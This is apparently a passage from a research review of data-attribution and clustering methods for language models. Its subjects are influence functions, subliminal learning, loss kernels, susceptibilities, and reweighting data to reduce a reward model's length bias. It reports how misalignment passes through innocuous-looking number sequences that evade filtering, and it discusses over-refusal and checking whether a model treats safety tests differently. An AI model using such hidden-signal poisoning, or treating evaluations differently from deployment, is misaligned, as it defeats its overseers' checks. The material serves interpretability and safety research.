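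Deleting or doubling the examples had inconsistent effects across four models, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the examples so that their answers declined the question made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer it had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than for randomly chosen examples. Rewriting worked with examples from either end of the ranking, probably because many of them involved unanswerable questions, whether or not the original answer said so.

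The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on one set of harmful prompts. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.792.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
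| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Influence scores helped when the goal was to make the model refuse more. Random examples were about as effective as influential ones at making it less safe on these prompts, though influential ones were more effective on some other benchmarks. The safer models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The most effective rewriting lowered the score on a test of this problem from 0.516 to 0.252.

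This is a good argument for using influence scores to decide where to add new training content. It doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour, because rewriting them replaces their content instead of only removing it. The paper acknowledges that the influence formula doesn't predict the effect of rewriting. Rosser and Lee's main finding therefore still applies to anyone who hopes to remove a behaviour by deleting the examples that caused it.

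### When gradients beat reading the data

If the harmful content is visible, it is hard to do better than reading the training data. Reading also works before training, whereas influence scores require a trained model and a behaviour that someone has already noticed. But gradient methods can cost less than having a language model read the data. Goodfire spent about $320 on its gradient method and $500 on its language-model judge, compared with $30 for running the probe once it had been built. Most of EK-FAC's compute goes into fitting the curvature once, so the compute per behaviour falls as the list of behaviours grows, while a judge has to reread every document for each behaviour.

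Gradients have added information beyond the text when all the examples read as bad but only some do much damage, as in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. They should be most useful when the text gives no clue. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the resulting misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a judge reading them would have had no reason to flag any.

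Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could find the responsible data in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*. They used number sequences that passed on a preference for a particular animal, and tested three animals on each of three models. The method worked best for dogs on a Qwen model. Training on the 30% of sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest produced the full effect, while training on the lowest-ranked ones reduced the model's preference for dogs below its original level. The difference in effect between high- and low-ranked sequences was much smaller for elephants. On OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole sequences was close to useless for every animal except dogs.

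Scoring individual tokens was more reliable. The researchers trained one model on the top tenth of tokens and another on the bottom tenth, then divided the difference between them by the full effect of the fine-tuning. With EK-FAC, this ratio was between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting. Simpler gradient comparisons had no significant effect in more than a third of settings. Averaging over a sequence probably dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry.

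Another method usually did better at the token level. It looks for tokens where models with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. But those other models have to be trained, so an investigator would need some idea of which traits to compare. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a readable prompt that describes what a dataset teaches, which could suggest traits to compare. EK-FAC doesn't require comparison models, but it does require examples of the unwanted behaviour. Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't explain why it worked for some animals and models and not others, so a developer would have to retrain on the filtered data to find out whether the filtering had worked.

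## Can patterns of loss show which inputs a model handles in the same way?

Clustering methods sort inputs into groups that a model seems to handle alike, and a person then works out what each group has in common. Unlike data attribution, these methods don't require someone to have noticed a behaviour first. In principle, an auditor could use them to check whether a model treats safety tests as a separate category.

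Three such methods are based on the idea that if a model relies on the same weights for two inputs, changing those weights should affect the losses on both. The methods differ in how the weights change.

| Method | What changes the weights | What the method compares | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | An imaginary, very small step | The directions of the gradients | Weights |
| POLCA | Training itself | When the loss on each input fell | Many saved checkpoints |
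| Loss kernel | Random noise around the trained values | How losses rise and fall together | Weights and training data |

### Clustering by gradient

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why average loss falls smoothly as language models get bigger, although particular abilities often appear suddenly. They proposed that a model's knowledge is made up of skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. In their account, models learn the most frequently used skills first, and bigger models learn more of the less frequently used ones.

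To look for quanta in a real model, they measured the cosine similarity of gradients, which is the product of two gradients divided by both their lengths. The gradients (0.5, −2) and (1, −1) from the first section have a product of 2.5 and lengths of 2.06 and 1.41, so their cosine is 0.86. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths stops inputs with large gradients from dominating the comparison.

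The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens, each with the text before it, in the smallest Pythia model. They chose only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave each one a probability of at least 90%. They then divided the tokens into 400 clusters using spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups items so that similarities are strong within groups and weak between them.

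In one cluster, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. The correct tokens were different numbers, so the cluster seems to reflect a rule and not just a shared answer. Most clusters involved predicting the same token each time, but Michaud and colleagues inspected them and judged that the reason for predicting it was usually the same throughout a cluster.

This procedure puts each token in exactly one cluster, as if predicting it took only one skill. The researchers call that assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contributed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the discovered quanta often don't match skills a person would recognise, and that the theory mostly ignores how skills build on one another.

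Michaud and colleagues also describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable. Even for this small model, with 19 million weights outside its embeddings, 10,000 gradients contain 190 billion numbers. Like other comparisons of raw gradients, the cosine changes when weights are arbitrarily rescaled. Shrinking one weight to a tenth of its size could change the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (10, 1) and (10, −1), raising their cosine from 0 to 0.98.

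### Clustering by loss history

The average loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on each token drops suddenly. Suppose the loss on each of four tokens drops from 2 to 0 in a single step, but at four different times. The average goes from 2 to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and then 0. With thousands of tokens, each drop would change the average so little that the curve would look smooth.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured this effect in a small network learning 64 tasks. Each task was to say whether certain bits in a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. The loss on each task fell abruptly, but the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task.

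The loss on a single token can also stay the same when a model changes. Suppose a training step changes a model's two weights by (−0.02, 0.01), and the gradient of the loss on a token is (1, 2). The change to the first weight lowers the loss by 0.02, and the change to the second raises it by 0.02. These effects cancel, although the model has got better at predicting the token in one respect and worse in another.

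Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduced POLCA to separate such changes. It has three steps:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the directions in weight space along which the average loss curves most sharply. Discard those along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since they mostly reflect weights bouncing back and forth.
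2. For each token and each direction, multiply the gradient along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it, and add a correction for curvature. Adding up the results over training gives the token a separate loss curve for each direction.
3. Within each direction, cluster the tokens whose curves have similar shapes, leaving out any that fit no cluster.

A token can belong to different clusters in different directions, so POLCA doesn't assume that each token needs only one skill.

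The researchers first tried it on a model with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. For example, 345 + 278 = 623 requires carrying a 1 into both the tens and the hundreds. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the answer's digits by position, because the model learned the positions at different times, but it didn't separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. In the table, a "hidden jump" is a sudden change that typically came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

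| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden jump |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss, split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Change in loss, split by POLCA's directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The figures for carries favour POLCA somewhat, because it clusters separately along dozens of directions and so has many more chances to produce one nearly pure cluster. But the researchers didn't have to search many directions, since one of the clusters along the second was already 90% carries.

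They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with one or two parts of speech. This is a lenient test, since "a token after punctuation" would pass. Some clusters were more specific, such as one that contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, similar phrases that don't rename anything, such as items in a list, formed a cluster whose loss moved the opposite way.

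Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA only on small models, and they consider the best choice of directions an open question. In the arithmetic experiment, they measured losses every 20 training steps, and saving checkpoints that often may be impractical for a large model. POLCA needs checkpoints from training, so an outsider who has only the final weights can't use it.

Most of these results depend on a person recognising what a cluster has in common. Minniti and colleagues instead tested their groups by building a working model from them. They first trained a small model to turn digits into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They then grouped its predictions according to when training updates helped them, which gave 13 candidate skills, and built a second model around these. The second model had 36% as many weights as the original and agreed with its top prediction 84.7%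 of the time. However, they also trained the second model to imitate the original's internal updates, so the agreement doesn't come from the grouping alone. They have not yet checked whether another training run would produce the same skills.

### The loss kernel

POLCA needs a record of training, but the loss kernel needs only the finished model and data like those it trained on. Adam and colleagues draw altered weights from this distribution:

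probability of *w* ∝ exp(−β × training loss at *w*) × exp(−(γ/2) × squared distance between *w* and the trained weights)

The first factor makes weights with a high training loss unlikely, and a larger β makes them even less likely. The second factor keeps *w* close to the trained weights, and a larger γ keeps it closer. Without the second factor, the samples could drift to a completely different solution with a low loss.

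Nobody can calculate this distribution directly for a neural network, so the researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD starts from the trained weights. Each step moves the weights to lower the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards their starting point and adds random noise. The weights keep moving around the region of low loss. The researchers record the loss on every input they want to compare at each step they retain.

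Suppose they record the losses on three inputs under four sets of altered weights:

| Altered weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

To find the covariance of A and B, we subtract each input's average loss from its losses, multiply the results row by row and take the mean. In the first row, A is 0.5 below its average and B is 1 below, so the product is 0.5. The other rows also give 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5. For A and C, the products are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, so the covariance is 0.

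The covariance is larger for inputs whose losses vary a lot, so the researchers often divide it by the standard deviations of both losses to get the correlation. The standard deviations are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so their correlation is 0.5 / (0.5 × 1) = 1. A and C have a correlation of 0. With only four samples, these correlations could easily be coincidences, but the researchers used thousands of samples.

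Adam and colleagues prove that if a model uses completely separate weights for two tasks, the covariance between inputs from different tasks is zero. Both factors in the formula then split into one part for each set of weights, so the two sets vary independently. But a covariance of zero doesn't prove that the weights are separate. For example, if the loss on one input rises in proportion to a weight and the loss on another rises with its square, the effects of moving the weight up and down by equal amounts cancel out, so the covariance is zero although both losses depend on the same weight.

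They tested the prediction on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. A map based on the correlations showed one cluster for each task and a third, smaller cluster for problems that divide zero, where the answer is always zero.

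This was an easy test because the two tasks used separate sets of symbols, so anyone could have sorted the problems by looking at the symbols. The researchers had separated them to encourage the model to use different weights for each task. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know enough about the model's internals to say whether it uses separate mechanisms.

Their larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They computed correlations between 10,000 images in three hours on four A100 chips. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and the animals divided further into groups such as dogs, primates and birds. These groupings broadly agree with WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Some of the closest matches had more to do with appearance than meaning, such as a fluffy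 fur coat and fluffy animals.

The kernel can also find examples that a model has memorised. Adam and colleagues trained the classifier with 1,000 mislabelled images. A model can't use general features to predict a wrong label, so it needs precise weights, and small changes to them disturb the prediction. The variance of the loss averaged 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and it distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.958. A developer could use this to find errors in training data without first deciding what kind to look for.

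### The same covariance as a measure of influence

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the same covariance to estimate how a training example *z* affects a behaviour:

Bayesian influence = −Cov(loss on *z*, behaviour), taken over the altered weights

To see why this works, suppose the four sets of weights in the table are equally likely and we count example A slightly more by adding 0.1 times its loss to the total training loss. With β = 1, this multiplies the probability of each set by *e* to the power of −0.1 times its loss on A. The two sets with a loss of 1 on A become more likely (26.2% each) and the other two less likely (23.8% each). The average loss on B falls from 3 to 2.95. This drop of 0.05 is 0.1 times the covariance of the losses on A and B. The average loss on C doesn't change, because its covariance with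 the loss on A is zero.

If the loss around the trained weights is shaped like a simple bowl, the main term in this covariance is the classical influence function with damping constant γ. The Bayesian version can handle layer types that EK-FAC can't, and it scores individual pairs of tokens. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, "She" was strongly correlated with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

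How well it predicts retraining depends on the model. On a small image classifier, Kreer and colleagues found it did about as well as EK-FAC and better than TRAK, but every method's scores varied a lot between random seeds. The researchers say either the linear datamodelling score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the real effects of individual examples.

The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 14 million weights on Wikipedia text, the method had a datamodelling score of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for multiplying gradients. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampling settings. The researchers blame the sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap.

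The compute needed also depends on the size of the model. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the image classifier. On the largest Pythia models tested, with 18 queries and 400 training passages, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster because it doesn't have to fit the curvature first. That advantage would shrink with many more queries. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows how accurate the Bayesian scores were on them.

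Other researchers have adopted the method. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* uses it as a second way to score rewritten training examples, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies it to anomaly detection. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks the scores during training, including those of examples the model hasn't trained on yet. The method can score these examples because the covariance only measures how the current model's losses rise and fall together. A high score therefore doesn't show that an example was in the training data, let alone that it caused the behaviour.

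### Patterns that come from the method

Some of the structure in a loss kernel has little to do with what the model has learned. Adding noise to the weights of a classifier's last layer might make it slightly more likely to answer "terrier", which lowers the loss on every picture labelled "terrier". Adam and colleagues found that ten steps of SGLD on an untrained model were enough to recover the labels of its inputs perfectly. They therefore removed all links between images with the same label before drawing their ImageNet map.

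In a language model, the label is the next token, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* leaves out pairs with the same token when it averages scores over groups. Adam and colleagues warn that gradient methods have a similar problem with labels, which may partly explain why most of Michaud and colleagues' clusters involved predicting a single token.

The sampling settings also affect which groups appear. The ImageNet kernel tended to match images by colour when γ was low, and matched them by their place in WordNet when γ was high. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, so the WordNet grouping doesn't depend on one precise setting. Both groupings could be real, since a network may use colour for some purposes and object type for others. But a researcher who picks γ because the map looks sensible can't use the map as evidence that the model organises images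 sensibly.

Kreer and colleagues report a disagreement that may have a similar cause. Using EK-FAC, they estimated that training on pictures of oranges made a classifier worse at recognising a lemon, but using the Bayesian method, they estimated that it made the classifier better. They suggest that both could be right, because oranges help the model to recognise fruit in general, but "orange" and "lemon" are also competing labels. An investigator deciding whether to remove the oranges would reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

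Two-dimensional maps can also mislead. Two dimensions can't exactly represent the correlations among 10,000 images, so Adam and colleagues used UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours. Distances between faraway clusters on such a map mean little, and UMAP can make gradual variation look like separate groups. As a useful check, they used the same settings to map the classifier at different stages of training. The maps showed almost no structure before training, then a rough division between animals and objects, and later finer groups such as dogs.

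They also measured the structure without using the map. For each image, they took the 30 most correlated images with a different label and counted how often these shared a WordNet category with it. They divided that rate by the rate for random pairs to get the "lift", which was above 1 and was higher for images with more specific labels. This is better evidence than the map, though the correlated images may simply look alike, as related animals often do.

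Agreement with human categories is an imperfect test. The ImageNet classifier had learned to predict labels taken from WordNet, so some agreement was likely. A language model might group its inputs in a useful way that has no name, and a researcher checking clusters against parts of speech would count this as a failure. The model also may not use the named categories, even if a probe can detect them in its activations.

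In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find the directions in two Pythia models' activations that correspond to 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech. To check whether these concepts matter to the loss, they measured how much of the loss gradient lay along each direction, compared with a control probe trained on random labels. From training step 64 onwards, the concept's share of the gradient was larger than the control's in about 90% of their measurements on the larger model. One exception was a measure of how strongly three neighbouring tokens are associated, whose share stayed close to the control's throughout. If a clustering method ignored that concept, this would not be evidence that the method had failed.

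## Do groupings found from losses match real mechanisms, and can they guide training?

Unlike the loss kernel, which only compares inputs with one another, susceptibilities connect each input to named components of the model. Researchers can therefore check these connections against mechanisms they have established in other ways. They can also invert the calculation to choose training data that should change the model in a particular way.

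### What one susceptibility measures

Take a component, such as an attention head, and alter its weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. Let φ be the resulting rise in *L*, the model's average loss over all the data. The component's susceptibility to a token in its context is

χ = −Cov(φ, loss on the token − *L*)

where the covariance is over altered weights drawn in much the same way as for the loss kernel.

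Suppose a head has only two equally likely versions, and two tokens, A and B, respond to them differently:

| Version of the head | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss on A | Rise in loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The head's susceptibility is −0.04 to A and +0.005 to B. The negative value means that damaging the head worsens predictions of A more than predictions in general. If A counted slightly more in the training data, the altered version would become less likely, and the expected value of φ would fall. Each susceptibility therefore estimates how one component would respond to a little more of one token in one context.

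### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 collections, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. Each token had a list of 32 susceptibilities, one per component. They linked each token to the 45 with the most similar lists, then searched for clusters with low conductance, roughly the share of a cluster's links that lead outside it. They found 510 clusters.

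Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication are in a different cluster from asterisks for italics, and opening quotation marks are mostly in different clusters from closing ones. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names "h", "u" and "y" after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster descriptions and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, the researchers judged that most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

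The researchers also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. For 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%), a feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. Most of these features were rarely active on other clusters. But the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The researchers also warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features can be active on a token that belongs to only one cluster. The two methods could also agree because both detect obvious patterns in the text, whether or not the model has a separate mechanism for each pattern.

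A more informative check replaced the sampling distribution with random noise, which alters the weights without regard to the loss. This gave 288 clusters, more than half as many as the original distribution produced. However, they were smaller on average, contained less varied tokens and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks, so the loss does contribute something to the groupings.

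The groups partly persisted in five larger models with up to 1.4 billion weights. When Gordon and colleagues linked the tokens using a larger model's susceptibilities, the original clusters still had much lower conductance than random groups. Clustering the tokens from scratch with the larger models gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder with more weights. So the clusters aren't unique to one small model, but all these models were trained on the same kind of text and could handle the same patterns through different mechanisms.

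### Counting the directions that data pin down

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights. The volume of weights that raise the loss by at most ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

Suppose a model's two weights move by *u* and *v* from their trained values. If the loss rises by *u*² + *v*², the low-loss region is a disc. Dividing ε by four divides its area by four, so λ = 1. If the loss rises by (*u* + *v*)², the weights can move by equal amounts in opposite directions without changing the loss. The region is a strip, and dividing ε by four halves its area, so λ = ½.

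Each direction that the data determine in this ordinary way adds ½ to the coefficient, a direction along which the loss rises only with the fourth power of the distance adds ¼, and a free direction adds nothing. In the earlier toy model *abx*, the data determine only the product *ab*, so the coefficient is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the gradients at these two points are very different.

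The coefficient λ counts directions but ignores how strongly the data constrain each one. It would be the same if the loss rose by 100*u*² instead of *u*². Practical estimates of λ can depend on both the number of directions and their curvature. Researchers sample altered weights, average the rise in loss and multiply it by a number that sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. When that number is small, each direction contributes in proportion to its curvature. When it is large, every direction with enough curvature contributes about ½, so the estimate depends on how many such directions there are.

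### A comparison with a known circuit

Researchers can test these measures against a mechanism only if they identified the mechanism without using the measures. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, chose bracket matching in Pythia-1B. To predict the right closing bracket after a string such as "( [ ] (", the model has to track which brackets are open. Its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too.

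The researchers first removed the output of each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the processing layers between them). With further interventions, they identified a circuit of 26 components that encodes each bracket, tracks the open ones, identifies the required type and produces the answer. To check the circuit, they deleted the information about open brackets from the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random information of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

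They then measured two things for every component at 154 checkpoints. The first was the causal effect of removing the component, which is how much the model's predictions changed. The second was the Fisher trace, which sums the curvature of the loss over all the directions in which the component's weights can move. For each component, they correlated the changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median of these partial rank correlations was 0.51, and 97% were positive.

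Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. A component's curvature had a correlation of 0.50 with the median causal effect of all components, almost as high as with the component's own effect. The table gives the same comparison for two other measures.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | Correlation with the median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
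| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of pinned-down directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The last measure, the gain Fisher, is how sharply the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. It is clearly specific to the component, but it is also nearly a small version of the intervention it predicts, since removing an output means scaling it to zero. After adjusting for the gain Fisher, the researchers found almost no remaining relationship between the Fisher trace and the causal effect.

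The count is more independent of the intervention, but its correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't increase the count. An auditor who tracked only the count could therefore miss a circuit growing stronger.

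Redundant components cause another problem, because their separate effects can understate their joint effect. Removing all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. Changes in the heads' total curvature tracked changes in that sum (0.71) but not changes in the joint effect (0.03).

At the end of training, an estimate of the learning coefficient ranked the components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, but the researchers had only 177 positions to score and had not identified a circuit for that setting. Adding noise of the same absolute size to every weight, instead of noise in proportion to typical weights, raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. This also changed the overall amount of noise, but it suggests that some of the disagreement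 came from an arbitrary choice of units.

### The sampler leaves the region it should describe

Ji and colleagues also found a problem that could affect many earlier results. Loss kernels, Bayesian influence functions and susceptibilities usually rely on SGLD to sample weights that are close to the trained ones and still work well. Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the model's predictions barely change, requiring, among other things, that accuracy change by no more than two percentage points. They then checked whether SGLD stayed in that region.

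They ran the sampler twice at each of four stages of training, on five components and on the whole model. With the standard settings of a reference software library, none of the 48 runs ended inside the region. With the smaller of two step sizes, the weights typically moved by about three times their usual size. The sampler also trained the model on the small set of test strings, which pushed the loss below its starting value. As a result, at least 21 of the 24 estimates of the learning coefficient were negative, though the true coefficient cannot be.

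With other settings, which Ji and colleagues had used to survey all the components, the whole model's average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats. That is almost as bad as guessing evenly among all the tokens in the vocabulary, which would give about 10.8. A much stronger pull towards the trained weights kept all 48 runs inside the region, but the loss then had almost no influence and the samples were mostly random noise. For their main measurements, the researchers instead drew small random perturbations directly and discarded any outside the region.

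The earlier studies may not have had this problem, because they used other models and settings. Gordon and colleagues, for example, used a modified version of SGLD, and their comparison with plain noise shows that the loss did affect their clusters. But a covariance equals the effect of reweighting an example only if the samples come from the intended distribution. If the sampler moves far away, two inputs may have similar scores because a badly damaged model fails on them in similar ways.

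Such scores can still contain information. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the model gradually learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, and the SGLD estimates followed this overall trend but not the changes from one checkpoint to the next. The more careful local measures didn't follow the trend. Researchers who use SGLD could make their results much easier to interpret by reporting how far the samples' losses and predictions moved.

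### Running the calculation backwards

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to decide how to change the training data. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each property they want to control and a column for each training example. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor,

change in properties = χ × change in the examples' weights

Patterning inverts this equation. There are usually far more examples than properties, so many reweightings would have the desired effect, and the method picks the smallest. Suppose we want to raise one property by 1, and two examples have susceptibilities of 3 and 4. We could raise the first example's weight by 1/3 and leave the second alone. Raising their weights by 0.12 and 0.16 has the same effect, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, and is the smallest change that does.

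Their first demonstration used a language model with 3 million parameters and a known mechanism, the induction circuit, which helps a model repeat phrases. After "the cat … the", for example, the circuit makes "cat" more likely. Earlier research had found that one pattern in this model's susceptibilities linked repeated phrases to the heads in the circuit. Wang and Murfet used this pattern to select tokens, then tried several training weights for those tokens, training four new models with each. Giving the tokens a weight of zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. A weight of four made it form sooner, and often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

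The second demonstration was about which of two rules a model learns for judging whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Its answers on the missing strings show which rule it learned.

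Theory predicts that when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. With *n* examples, the odds are roughly *n* to the power of the difference between the coefficients, so a difference of 0.5 would give odds of 100 to 1 with 10,000 examples. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, and Wang and Murfet only hypothesise that the prediction also applies to it. They looked for examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, generated more examples like them, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

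| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" strings | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means the models count, and an accuracy near 1 means they check nesting. Both datasets had the intended effect, even though the two rules give the same answers on all the added strings. But only the "almost nested" strings achieved it in the planned way, by raising the nesting rule's coefficient. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, and the nesting rule's fell more.

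### Removing a bias from a reward model

A reward model scores replies, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted replies, so chatbots can learn to write that way whether or not it helps. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tried to remove this bias from a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

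The researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the correct reply from a pair. In Easy pairs, the correct reply is longer or more formatted. In Normal pairs, the styles match, and in Hard pairs, the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. The researchers calculated how each training pair affected the expected loss on these three groups. They then chose weights for the training pairs that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on the others, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs.

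A second version used 15 losses, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning with 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
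| Patterning with 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first version gained 14.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on Easy ones. A model that stops relying on style should lose some accuracy on Easy pairs. But accuracy also fell slightly on Normal pairs, where style doesn't help, so the model had become less biased without getting better at judging content.

The closest existing method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features from sparse autoencoders while the reward model runs. Its largest gain on Hard pairs was 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench to choose the features. The two methods were tested on different reward models, so these results don't show which is better. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. A simpler baseline, reweighting pairs by length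 alone, did much worse. It overcorrected so much that the model scored higher on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and it reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 far more.

As a side effect, the first version of patterning cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy pairs involving safety-related requests that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected reply was a refusal and the preferred reply was more than twice as long. Patterning had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, probably in part because they favour longer replies. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the model kept its full gain on Hard pairs. This is a much clearer success than most earlier attempts to remove behaviours by filtering data, although the researchers were explaining a change they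 had caused themselves.

Without any new susceptibility calculations, the same weights also improved accuracy on Hard pairs in other Gemma models, by 16.0 points in one with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points.

The evaluation favours patterning, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test. RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent test either, because the researchers also looked at it when choosing their settings. The reweighting was far too large for the small-change equation to be reliable. Wang and colleagues say the equation gives only a direction for the change, and that its usefulness for such strong reweighting is an empirical finding.

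### Is successful steering evidence about mechanisms?

Interventions based on susceptibilities should work if susceptibilities describe a model's mechanisms, but they could also work if susceptibilities only predict how training examples affect losses. The reward-model experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it controlled benchmark losses and didn't target any internal component. It is good evidence that susceptibilities work as a form of data attribution. The weights' success on other Gemma models suggests that they reflect something about the training pairs more than the workings of one model. A useful comparison would be to fill the same matrix with ordinary influence scores and see whether the resulting weights work as well.

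The parentheses experiment included a prediction about the solutions' geometry. For the "almost equal" strings, the models changed in the desired direction even though that prediction was wrong, so getting the desired change doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

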